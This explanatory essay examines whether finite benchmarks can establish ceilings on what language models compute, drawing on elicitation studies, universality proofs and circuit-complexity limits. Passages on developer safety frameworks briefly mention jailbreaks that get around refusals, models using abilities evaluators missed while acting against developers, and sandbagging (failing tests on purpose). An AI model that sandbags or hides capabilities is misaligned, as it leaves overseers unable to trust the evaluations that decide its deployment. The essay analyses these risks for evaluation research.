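# Whether finite benchmark suites can bound what a model can compute

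## What a failed test shows and what a ceiling claims

A benchmark suite is a fixed, finite set of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. Researchers and companies use these suites to measure language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One well-known suite, GPQA, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, and a model's score is the share it gets right. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a GPQA score of 87% as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) objected that the questions cover only three sciences and don't necessarily test reasoning, so the claim goes much further than the evidence.

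That complaint concerns the 87%. For the other 13%, roughly 58 questions, the problem is whether a wrong answer shows that the model could not have given the right one. A floor is a lower bound on ability (the model can do at least this), and a ceiling is an upper bound (the model cannot do more than this, under stated conditions). Few people doubt that a suite can establish floors. They disagree about whether any finite suite can establish a ceiling, partly because researchers have proved that some neural networks are computationally universal, meaning they can run any computer program given a suitable input and enough memory and time.

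### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, define a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the list and runs the function again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The growing text is the only thing passed from one run to the next, apart from stored results that the model could recompute from that text.

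The bare model is the trained weights alone, run once per output token. The system is the model together with its prompt, tools, memory, sampling method (the rule for picking tokens) and any program that calls it repeatedly. A benchmark score always describes a system, because running a benchmark requires choosing at least a prompt and a sampling method.

Letting a model write out intermediate steps can make a large difference, and multiplication is a simple example. To multiply 12 × 34, a model that must answer at once has to produce 408 in its first run or two. A model with room to write can put down 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the sum. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout for training examples. Intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers is called a chain of thought. *On the Cost and Benefit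 of Chain of Thought* (2026) attributes the advantage to what a model has to learn. A model that writes out steps can work out larger products using only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition, while one that doesn't may have to learn the larger products as a separate task. Language models generally fail at multi-digit multiplication when they cannot write anything down.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the same effect on GSM8K, a suite of school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 800 of them twice. With a limit of 32 output tokens, enough to state an answer but not to work through the problem, it got 23.1% right. With the same weights, but a prompt asking for steps and a limit of 2,048 tokens, it got 91.1% right. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded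 that the model could not solve about three-quarters of the problems.

Prompting for steps is one kind of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance. Other kinds include tools, repeated attempts and further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the best score it could reach with better elicitation. For Qwen on GSM8K, the gap in the short-answer test was at least 68 percentage points. This is a lower bound because 91.1% is only the best result so far, and no number of test runs can establish the true gap.

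An evaluator also can't assume that prompting a model to write out its steps will produce its best score. On HumanEval, a suite of 164 programming tasks, Kurtulush found that this prompt lowered the same model's score from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the larger Qwen-2.5-32B's from 62.2% to 85.4%. The best method depends on the task and the model, and evaluators find it by trying different ones. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, points out that people have sometimes drawn previously unseen abilities out of models long after release.

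### One success against every possible use

One successful demonstration is enough to show that a model can do X, because the claim is only that some way of using the model works. The claim that a model cannot do X covers every prompt, tool, sampling method and program that anyone could wrap around it, and a failed test rules out only one of these. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens. Since no one can test them all, a ceiling needs more than failed tests. It also needs either a proof that covers every input at once or an assumption about which inputs matter.

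Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* on this asymmetry. Their main example comes from computer security. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. When a later project gave the same model a better supporting program, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several.

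Failures also have causes unrelated to ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and scoring software that misreads the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. Kurtulush ran into the last of these causes. Once the scoring software extracted the answers correctly, written steps significantly lowered the score in only one case, the small Qwen model on HumanEval.

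A success sets a floor on what a model can compute only if luck and memory don't explain it. On a suite with four options per question, blind guessing gets about a quarter right, and a model may have seen the test questions during training. (Kurtulush raises this worry about scores of up to 95% on ARC, a suite of school science questions.) In practice, finite testing can meet this demanding standard by showing good results over many fresh problems.

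One trained model's failure also does not establish a limit on its architecture, because the same architecture may succeed with different weights. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Ordinary training left it below 1% accuracy, and a 12-layer network did no better. They then trained the two-layer design on examples that included written steps, and gradually removed the steps until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy, still answering directly. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) had already reported a 12-layer network that multiplied 15-digit numbers directly after suitable training.

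Retraining may turn a model into a different one rather than show what the original could do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering a model's internal states can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. This distinction is less helpful for safety than it looks, because someone who holds the weights can train the model further, and evaluators who leave training out of their elicitation may miss capabilities that person would find.

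### Three meanings of "can compute"

Some of the disagreement about ceilings comes from the word "can", which people use in at least three ways:

- In principle: some input exists that makes the model do it.
- Within a budget: someone with a given amount of money, time, skill and access could get the model to do it.
- In ordinary use: the model will do it when people use it in the normal way.

The in-principle meaning of "can compute" is the most generous, and it needs a restriction to be meaningful. A prompt that contains the number 408 and a request to repeat it will make almost any model output the product of 12 and 34. The claim has to be that one recipe for writing prompts works across all problems of the kind, and that the recipe doesn't do the multiplying itself. How much of the computation may go into writing the prompt is a contentious question in arguments from universality.

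For the budget meaning, suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1% for ten attempts, 63% for a thousand, and more than 99% for five thousand. Someone who can run five thousand attempts and recognise the right answer among them will almost certainly get a solution from the model, while someone limited to ten attempts is unlikely to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability in a similar way, sorting tasks by the model's probability of success under a fixed computing budget. It classes tasks with a probability near zero as impossible and those above a chosen threshold as reliably solvable, with an unstable region in between. A task classed as impossible may still have a small chance of success, and a larger budget or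 a better prompt can move a task from one group to another.

In its narrowest sense, a ceiling covers only what a model does in ordinary use. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may score zero on a suite of such questions, but someone with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) might still get the answers from it.

Anything a system does in ordinary use, it can also do within a modest budget, and anything it can do within a budget is possible in principle. A limit that holds in principle therefore holds for every budget and every ordinary user, while a limit in ordinary use does not show what a determined attacker could achieve. Definitions of capability can hide this difference. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present when a model's average score over many questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording.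 By that standard, a model that succeeds with one peculiar prompt and fails with all the others lacks the capability, even though an attacker who finds that prompt can use it.

All of this assumes that the system stays the same, and often it doesn't. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a clear example. The task is to multiply out a long string of elements of a mathematical group, which is a bit like following a long series of shuffles and reporting the final order. For a group called A5, a theorem sets a ceiling on a model's accuracy once experimenters erase its chain of thought. For two comparison groups, the theory allows full accuracy even then. When the experimenters replaced the written steps with filler of the same length, every open model they tested fell to the baseline score on all three groups. With the steps in place, the models solved the three about equally often. The A5 ceiling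 therefore applies to models without their written steps, and models that write out their steps routinely exceed it. The test scores also look the same for all three groups, so it takes the theorem to show that the failure on A5 was unavoidable.

Kurtulush's 23.1% has no such backing, because the theorem that motivated the study applies to Qwen-2.5-7B only for prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens.

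Newer models make it harder to tell what is being tested. In May 2025, no model in the informal check *LLM Mental Math* (2025) solved the hardest problem, a nine-digit multiplication. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right. Those are different models, so their success doesn't refute a ceiling on the older ones. Bai and colleagues also point out that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. If so, the perfect score is a lower bound on what the model and its tools can do together, and may be little evidence about the weights.

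### Why developers want a ceiling

Floors are not enough in practice, because AI companies justify releasing models partly by claiming that the models lack certain dangerous abilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI made a ceiling claim when it released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, stating that neither model reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Yet according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the same framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The two statements are compatible only if something beyond the test score supports the conclusion that an ability not seen in testing is absent.

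Anthropic has the same difficulty and has been fairly open about it. In 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, covers several risks, including AI systems sabotaging the work of the organisations that rely on them. An early argument against that risk may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and later ones may include assessments showing that models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024 the company had also admitted that some of its tests lacked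 basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. The 68-point gap on GSM8K is a reason to take that omission seriously.

Governments now have a stake in such claims too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

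The kind of ceiling a developer needs depends on the danger. For misuse by people, a ceiling within a budget would be enough, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that evaluators test with stand-in adversaries at least as dangerous as the real users. It acknowledges that no stand-in can represent the whole machine-learning research community, which is roughly what a company faces once it publishes a model's weights. A human budget may be the wrong measure for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, the model might use abilities that human evaluators failed to draw out.

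There are four main views on whether such ceilings can be established. Some people hold that universality rules out a ceiling, because a network that can run any program fails only when it lacks the right input, memory or time. Others derive ceilings from architecture and resources, because a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed output limit can do only a limited amount of computation, whatever the prompt. A third group, including Barnett and Thiergart, thinks that behavioural tests give only lower bounds, however many tasks a suite contains. The fourth view, common among people who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), is that evaluators can show that a model lacks a capability under stated assumptions, including the assumption that the model is not sandbagging, or failing on purpose.

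## The argument that general-purpose computation leaves no ceiling to find

The view that universality rules out a ceiling goes back to Alan Turing, a British mathematician who described an imaginary computing machine in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and the next state.

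According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person or device could carry out by following exact rules. Nobody can prove this, because "exact rules" is an informal idea, but a Turing machine can simulate every known model of computation.

Turing also showed that a single machine can simulate all the others. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine, along with that machine's input, from its tape and simulates it step by step. Its own table never changes, because the program is on the tape. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine so small that its table has only 30 entries, covering 15 states and two symbols. Anything that can carry out those entries, with unlimited tape, can run any computer program, however slowly.

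To prove that a neural network is computationally universal (or Turing complete), it is enough to show that it can imitate one universal machine. Such a network can in principle perform any computable task, regardless of which benchmark items it has failed.

### A computer made of simple neurons

In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build logic gates from artificial neurons that are either on or off. But a fixed number of on-off neurons has only finitely many states, so it cannot hold a Turing machine's unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag solved this in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) by storing the tape in the neurons' values, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The faster version below comes from their follow-up, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992).

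Their network is recurrent, meaning the neurons' values at one moment are inputs at the next. Each neuron multiplies the previous values of all the neurons by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. It then applies a clipping function, σ, which changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and leaves values in between unchanged.

Two stacks replace the tape, one holding the cells to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. A stack is a pile where you can only add an item to the top (push), remove the top item (pop) or look at it. Moving the head means popping a digit from one stack and pushing it onto the other.

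Each stack of binary digits is stored as a single number q, written in base four. The top item comes first after the point, a 0 in the stack becomes the digit 1, and a 1 in the stack becomes the digit 3. An empty stack is simply 0. Very simple arithmetic then does everything:

- To read the top item, compute σ(4q − 2).
- To check that the stack isn't empty, compute σ(4q).
- To push a digit b, replace q with q/4 + b/2 + 1/4.
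- To pop a top digit b, replace q with 4q − 2b − 1.

A stack with a 1 on top and a 0 beneath it is represented by 0.31 in base four, which is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top, a neuron computes 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25 and clips this to 1, the correct value. Popping that 1 gives 4 × 13/16 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, or 0.1 in base four, which represents a stack holding a single 0. Reading the new top gives 4 × 1/4 − 2 = −1, which clips to 0, again the correct value. Pushing another 1 onto the original stack gives 13/64 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 61/64, or 0.331 in base four.

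This choice of digits leaves a gap between stacks with a 0 on top, whose numbers run from 1/4 to just under 1/2, and stacks with a 1 on top, whose numbers run from 3/4 to just under 1. Because no stack's number falls in that gap, a neuron that can only add and clip reads the top digit as exactly 0 or exactly 1. In ordinary binary, 0.1000 and 0.0111 are close together although their first digits differ, so such a neuron couldn't separate them cleanly.

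The network also has to select whether to push, pop or leave a stack alone, without multiplying one neuron's value by another's. Siegelmann and Sontag used a control neuron c that is either 0 or 1, and computed σ(q + c − 1), which equals q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. The network computes every possible new value for the stack, sets all but the right one to 0, and adds them up. Simulating one step of the Turing machine takes four updates of the network.

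The 1991 paper estimated that fewer than 100,000 neurons would be enough for a universal network, and the 1992 paper lowered this to 1,058. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) lists the later records of 886, then 96, then 25, and gets down to nine by using a more powerful kind of neuron that can multiply. A universal network can therefore be very small, but it needs numbers of unlimited length, because a stack of a thousand binary digits takes a thousand base-four digits in one neuron. Even a little noise typically reduces such a network to a machine with finite memory.

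### Transformers that write out their own tape

Almost all current language models are transformers, which have no such feedback inside the network. One run passes the text through a fixed number of layers and stops. The feedback comes from the chain of thought, since the model reads back what it has written. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs of universality typically use the written tokens to record the Turing machine's state and tape contents, with each stretch of new text carrying out one more step. With no limit on the length of the chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine this way.

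*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that transformers can be Turing complete even when their size and numerical precision are fixed. Applied to a universal Turing machine, the proof implies that a single transformer can compute every computable function, provided that the prompt describes the right program and the context window (the text the model can read at once) is long enough. The paper also shows that the window only has to grow with the memory the computation uses. Earlier proofs had suggested that it must grow with the running time, which is often far greater.

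These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but leave open whether training ever produces them. Cui, Wei and He (2026) also object, in *Position*, a paper on how language models manage their context, that many of the published proofs let the window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the input. Strictly, those proofs describe an endless series of larger and larger models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window.

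### A proof about models that already exist

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead tested a commercially available model without changing its weights. They noticed that a language model generates text in much the same way as a Lag system works. The logician Hao Wang described Lag systems in 1963 as a very simple model of computation.

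A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it looks up the first few symbols of the string in the list, adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the rules look at two symbols and always output the first, abc becomes bca, then cab, then abc again. Other rules can change a symbol as it moves from the front of the string to the end, depending on the symbol to its right.

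Schuurmans and colleagues' construction imitates a Turing machine by storing three things in each symbol on the carousel: the contents of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is at that cell, and a marker that helps to move the head. Moving left is easy because the rules use the neighbour to the right, so the symbol just before the head can pick up the state from it. Moving right takes many trips round the carousel. In a string of n symbols, the head takes 2n steps to move left and n(n − 1)² + 3n to move right. For a string of 100 symbols, one move to the right takes 980,400 steps, and each step is a separate call to the language model.

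Almost every rule outputs one symbol, which keeps the string the same length. A few rules output two, which adds a blank cell when the head reaches the end of the tape. Without these few rules, the system could never use more memory than it started with, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that it would not be universal.

Their Lag system had 2,027 rules, and Gemini 1.5 Pro carried out every one. Google has since retired that version of Gemini, so outsiders can no longer check the result. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, 2026) therefore repeated the work on one of Meta's Llama 4 models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, built from Neary and Woods's thirty-entry machine. All but 14 of the rules turn two symbols into one.

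The researchers first gave each of the 249 symbols its own pair of tokens. They then looked for a system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, that would make the model follow the rules. The prompt contains the entire rule list, and an automated search found its final wording by trial and error, combining a plain description of the task with feedback about which rules the model had got wrong. The researchers also fixed the random seeds and made the model always choose its most probable token, so that the same input always gives the same output.

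With that prompt, the model gave the right output for all 1,857 pairs of symbols. An ordinary program holds the string, sends the model the system prompt and the first two symbols, appends the reply to the string, and moves along by one symbol. If the string is correct before a step, it is correct afterward, because the model has already given the right output for that exact input. By induction, the string stays correct for as long as the program runs, whatever computation it is carrying out.

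In effect, Lewandowski and colleagues gave the model a benchmark suite of 1,857 items, and its perfect score showed that it can compute at least anything a computer program can. A finite suite was enough because it covered every input the model would ever receive. GPQA, by contrast, is only a small sample of the questions someone might ask about science.

Lewandowski and colleagues then used untrained networks, whose random weights they kept frozen. In place of a system prompt, they trained a codebook made up of two small networks. An encoder turns each of the 249 symbols into a list of numbers as input to the random network, and a decoder turns that network's output back into a symbol. They trained the codebook until the combined system carried out all 1,857 rules.

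They tried this with an attention network (the central part of a transformer), a recurrent network, and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. Each network had to be above a certain minimum size. With lists of 64 numbers, every attempt succeeded for all three designs across 30 random starting points. Some codebooks were ready after about 1,000 rounds of training, out of a maximum of 20,000.

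### What Lewandowski and colleagues conclude

Researchers have reported that language models can't plan, reason logically or mathematically, explore, or correct their own mistakes without outside help. The evidence is often a simple task that a model failed. Lewandowski and colleagues answer that if a computer can do these things, a universal system can too, so the failures can't come from an inherent computational limit. They write that a failure to elicit some behaviour "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering".

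They also conclude that training can't be what makes a model able to compute, since random networks are already universal. Instead, training improves programmability, meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Someone has to construct a codebook to use a random network, while a trained model often needs only a sentence of English. On this account, the different ways of improving a chatbot all make it easier to prompt. Fine-tuning on examples and training on human ratings both take over some of the work of writing a good prompt, and models that reason at length before answering are searching for better prompts themselves.

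This fits some of the evidence, such as Qwen's much higher score on school word problems once it could write out its steps. But the claim is only about what is possible in principle. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice, and that a suitable prompt may be a long sequence with little structure, which is very hard to find.

### Why nobody can predict everything a universal system will do

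Universality also limits what evaluators can work out in advance. In the same 1936 paper, Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. If such a decider existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the decider to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the decider outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When the contrary program is given its own text, either output is wrong, so the decider cannot exist. Computer scientists call this the halting problem.

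In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can decide which programs have such a property.

The proof shows that answering any such question would solve the halting problem. Suppose an evaluator could reliably decide whether any given program will ever print a certain dangerous recipe. For any program P, the evaluator could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if P finishes. The evaluator could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do that.

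In a universal language-model system, the starting text contains the program, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every starting text whether the system will ever output a given sentence. Siegelmann and Sontag likewise noted in 1991 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a particular neuron in their networks will ever reach the value 1. The question is decidable for networks of on-off neurons, because they have only finitely many states to check.

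Rice's theorem rules out a single method for proving what every program will do, but engineers do prove things about particular programs, especially those they designed with proof in mind. The theorem also assumes unlimited running time. If a system always stops after a million tokens, an evaluator can determine what it does with a given prompt by running it.

If a system is universal, then for any computable task, some starting text would make the system carry it out. The only tasks beyond it in principle are those beyond every computer, such as solving the halting problem. The lack of a ceiling therefore follows from universality, not from Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem also implies that nobody can reliably sort the starting texts that lead to a harmful output from the ones that don't.

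### The loop and the memory outside the model

Llama's only role in this computer is to look up one rule at a time. An ordinary program holds the string, picks out two symbols at a time, collects the replies and continues for as long as necessary. All of the growing memory is in that program, so the proof is about the whole system rather than the model alone.

Cui and colleagues show that what a deployed system can compute depends heavily on the part outside the model. They describe the system as a fixed model, a fixed rule for picking tokens, and a context manager that decides which text the model reads next. If the manager replaces old text with summaries, as several coding assistants do, the system has only a fixed amount of memory, however long it runs. If the manager adds each new token to the end of the text and slides the window along, the memory can be as large as the input but no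 larger. More elaborate managers make the system universal. If the manager can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model does.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and give it a memory and tools. A single transformer with fixed numerical precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought, but an agent built from such transformers, with a memory and a few simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

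Schuurmans seems to take the objection seriously. His 2023 proof gave a language model an external memory and used text-matching software to manage it. The 2024 paper counts that software as a weakness because it does some of the computing for the model. The outer program in the newer proofs does much less. It never interprets the symbols, and it works the same way whichever program the string contains.

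The best reply is a comparison with ordinary computers. A processor chip can't hold an unlimited tape either. It needs separate memory chips and a clock to keep it running, yet nobody concludes that laptops aren't general-purpose computers. A laptop's memory is finite too, so it is universal only in the same idealised sense. The computation also depends on what the model outputs. If the model always repeated the first of its two symbols, the string would go round forever and compute nothing.

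Qiao and colleagues' experiments show that this division of labour can work in practice. They gave three small or medium-sized models arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one condition, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single reply. In the other, a software loop prompted the model for the next operation, then for the result of that operation, and wrote the result into the expression. The software did no arithmetic and gave no hints about whether an answer was right. The loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points on the longest expressions, but on short ones it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

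This reply seems right about systems, which matter more than bare models for most purposes because companies increasingly ship their models inside loops with memory. But it also means that universality belongs to a particular combination of model and outer program. The failures that Lewandowski and colleagues want to explain away mostly came from other combinations, in which a model had only one or a few responses to solve a problem. Some of those failures may reflect real limits of those set-ups. The proof also does not rule out a ceiling on the bare model, or on a system whose context manager the evaluator knows and controls.

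### The codebook and the rock

The result about random networks raises a different suspicion, that the codebook may be doing the computation. Before the codebook was trained, the random network contained no information about the 1,857 rules. Afterwards it appears to carry out all of them, although none of its weights changed, so the information must have gone into the codebook.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more extreme version of this puzzle when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The usual example is a rock, which passes through a long series of different physical states over an hour. Suppose we list those states in one column, list the states the automaton would pass through in a second, and treat the first column as a code for the second. Under that code, the rock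 has run the program. The argument has clearly gone wrong somewhere, because whoever wrote the second column did all the computing.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements an automaton only if it would still have moved to the state given by the automaton's table had the input been different. Putnam's code covers only what the rock did, so it fails this test.

The learned codebook passes this test. Lewandowski and colleagues fix the code before any computation starts and use it for every program and every input. The encoder handles only one symbol at a time, but a rule's output depends on a pair of symbols, and only the random network combines them. No codebook worked when the network was below the minimum size. Unlike a rock, then, the random network could not be replaced by just anything that changes over time.

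Still, the network may not contribute much. The outputs of 1,857 rules, written as a plain table, take up about 15,000 bits. A codebook that assigns 64 numbers to each of 249 symbols contains 15,936 numbers, each of which can store several bits, so it has plenty of room for the rules. The random network then only needs to mix two inputs in a complicated but consistent way, and many things can do that. A good control experiment would replace the network with something much cruder, such as a fixed formula that scrambles two lists of numbers together, and test how large the formula has to be before a codebook can be found.

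Schuurmans and colleagues had already proved that a 4-gram model, a table that picks each token by looking up the three before it, is universal when run in the same kind of outer loop. Nobody would expect such a table to plan a holiday or prove a theorem. The codebook result supports the claim that universality doesn't come from training, but it also means that universality isn't a useful way to tell a capable model from an incapable one.

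### A prompt that contains the algorithm

Llama's system prompt includes the full list of rules. For each pair of symbols, the model finds the matching line and copies the answer. To multiply 12 by 34 this way, someone would have to write a multiplication program, translate it into a form the thirty-entry machine can run, and encode it in the starting string. Anyone who can do that already knows how to multiply, so the success seems to show the prompter's ability rather than the model's.

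Defenders of the proof can reply that this is how all computers work. A laptop multiplies because somebody wrote a multiplication routine, and people still say, correctly, that the laptop can multiply. The system prompt contains no answers to any particular problem and stays the same for every program, so it isn't a cheat in the way that a prompt containing the number 408 would be. The starting string contains a method, but the system still has to carry it out, which may take millions of steps that the prompter could never do by hand.

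This works as a defence of the word "universal", but it is much less convincing as a claim about what a model can do for someone, which is what developers and governments need to know. A person who could write out a complete procedure for designing a dangerous virus, in enough detail for a thirty-entry machine, would have no use for a language model, because they could run the procedure far faster on a laptop. Universality has no bearing on the worry about AI models, which is that they might supply knowledge and methods their users lack.

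Part of the argument can be saved, because people can sometimes find a prompt that works without understanding why, and they may then get more out of the model than they put in. Lewandowski and colleagues' own system prompt came from an automated search. That search needed an answer key showing which rules the model had got wrong, but some tasks don't need one. For example, finding a flaw in software is hard, but checking that an attack succeeds on a test copy is easy. Someone could run thousands of prompts, keep whatever works, and get an attack that they could not have designed themselves.

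How long it takes to find a prompt that makes a model perform a given task depends heavily on the model. The search would be hopeless with a random network and no codebook, while a well-trained model might succeed on the first plain request. Both are universal, and they differ only in what Lewandowski and colleagues call programmability, which is a matter of degree. Programming a model takes time, money and skill. The universality proof guarantees that a suitable prompt exists for any computable task, but it doesn't limit how long that prompt is, how hard it is to find, or how many steps the system will then need. The proof therefore doesn't contradict an evaluator who claims that nobody with a given budget could get a model to do something.

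## Limits proved from a model's architecture and resources

Every universality proof assumes some unlimited resource, such as numbers of any length, a text that can keep growing or an outer program with all the memory it needs. To prove limits, complexity theorists instead fix the number of layers, the bits per number or the tokens of output, then show that no model with those constraints can do a certain task, whatever its weights or prompt.

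### Fixed precision makes a finite-state machine

If each neuron's value in Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network of 1,058 neurons is stored in 16 bits, a common size on the chips that run neural networks, its stacks can no longer grow without limit. Each stack item takes one base-four digit, or two bits, so a stack holds at most eight items. The whole network has 1,058 × 16 = 16,928 bits and therefore 2^16,928 possible states (about 10^5,096). Its next state depends only on its present state and the next input, so it is a finite-state machine. The same is true of any recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and fixed precision.

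No finite-state machine can check, for strings of every length, whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. When the number of possible run lengths exceeds the number of states, two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. It then gives the same verdict on i a's followed by i b's as on j a's followed by i b's, and one of those verdicts is wrong. The proof doesn't depend on training or on any unproved assumption, but it only guarantees a mistake somewhere among runs of up to 10^5,096 letters.

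A similar limit applies to a transformer that can read only the most recent stretch of text. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 different windows. If the model always picks its most probable token and never stops, some window must eventually recur, and from then on the output repeats forever.

Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, proved a much tighter limit for one design, in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. If the model uses floating-point numbers of fixed size, any endless output eventually repeats a loop that contains no token twice. Such a model can recognise inputs with exactly five a's, but not inputs with more a's than b's. The proof leaves out positional encodings, which tell a model where each token is in the text, but deployed models generally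 have some source of that information.

### One run through a transformer

Much stricter limits apply when a transformer has to answer in a single run. The proofs compare it with a circuit, a network of simple gates that turn bits into other bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps it needs when gates run in parallel whenever possible.

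TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using NOT, AND, OR and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

Each layer of a transformer computes weighted averages over the tokens, then does a small fixed calculation at every position. A shallow circuit with majority gates can add any number of values at once, so it can compute each layer in a fixed number of rounds, however long the prompt is. A 28-layer model needs 28 times as many rounds, which is still a fixed number. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives this result for models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the prompt length, by a few bits each time the prompt doubles. If the precision stays fixed, the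 model can solve only problems in AC0, the class for shallow circuits without majority gates.

TC0 includes even the multiplication of two numbers of any length, which fits with Bai and colleagues' two-layer network that learned to multiply directly. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot do, but the circuit argument can't be the reason, because a textbook circuit that works out all the carries in parallel adds numbers of any length in constant depth without majority gates.

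### Following a long series of swaps

The standard example of a task believed to lie outside TC0 is to report the final order of five cups after a list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person would do one swap at a time, but a parallel machine could combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, then combine the results in pairs until only one rearrangement is left. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while TC0 allows only a fixed number of rounds for lists of any length.

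In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmically many rounds. If a transformer could do this in one run for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think the classes are different, but nobody has proved it, so the five-cup limit is conditional. With four cups or fewer, the task is in TC0.

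The two-cup version gives an unconditional result, meaning one that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. If each instruction is either "swap" or "leave", the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that no AC0 circuit can determine this for inputs of every length, so a transformer with fixed precision can't do it in one run either.

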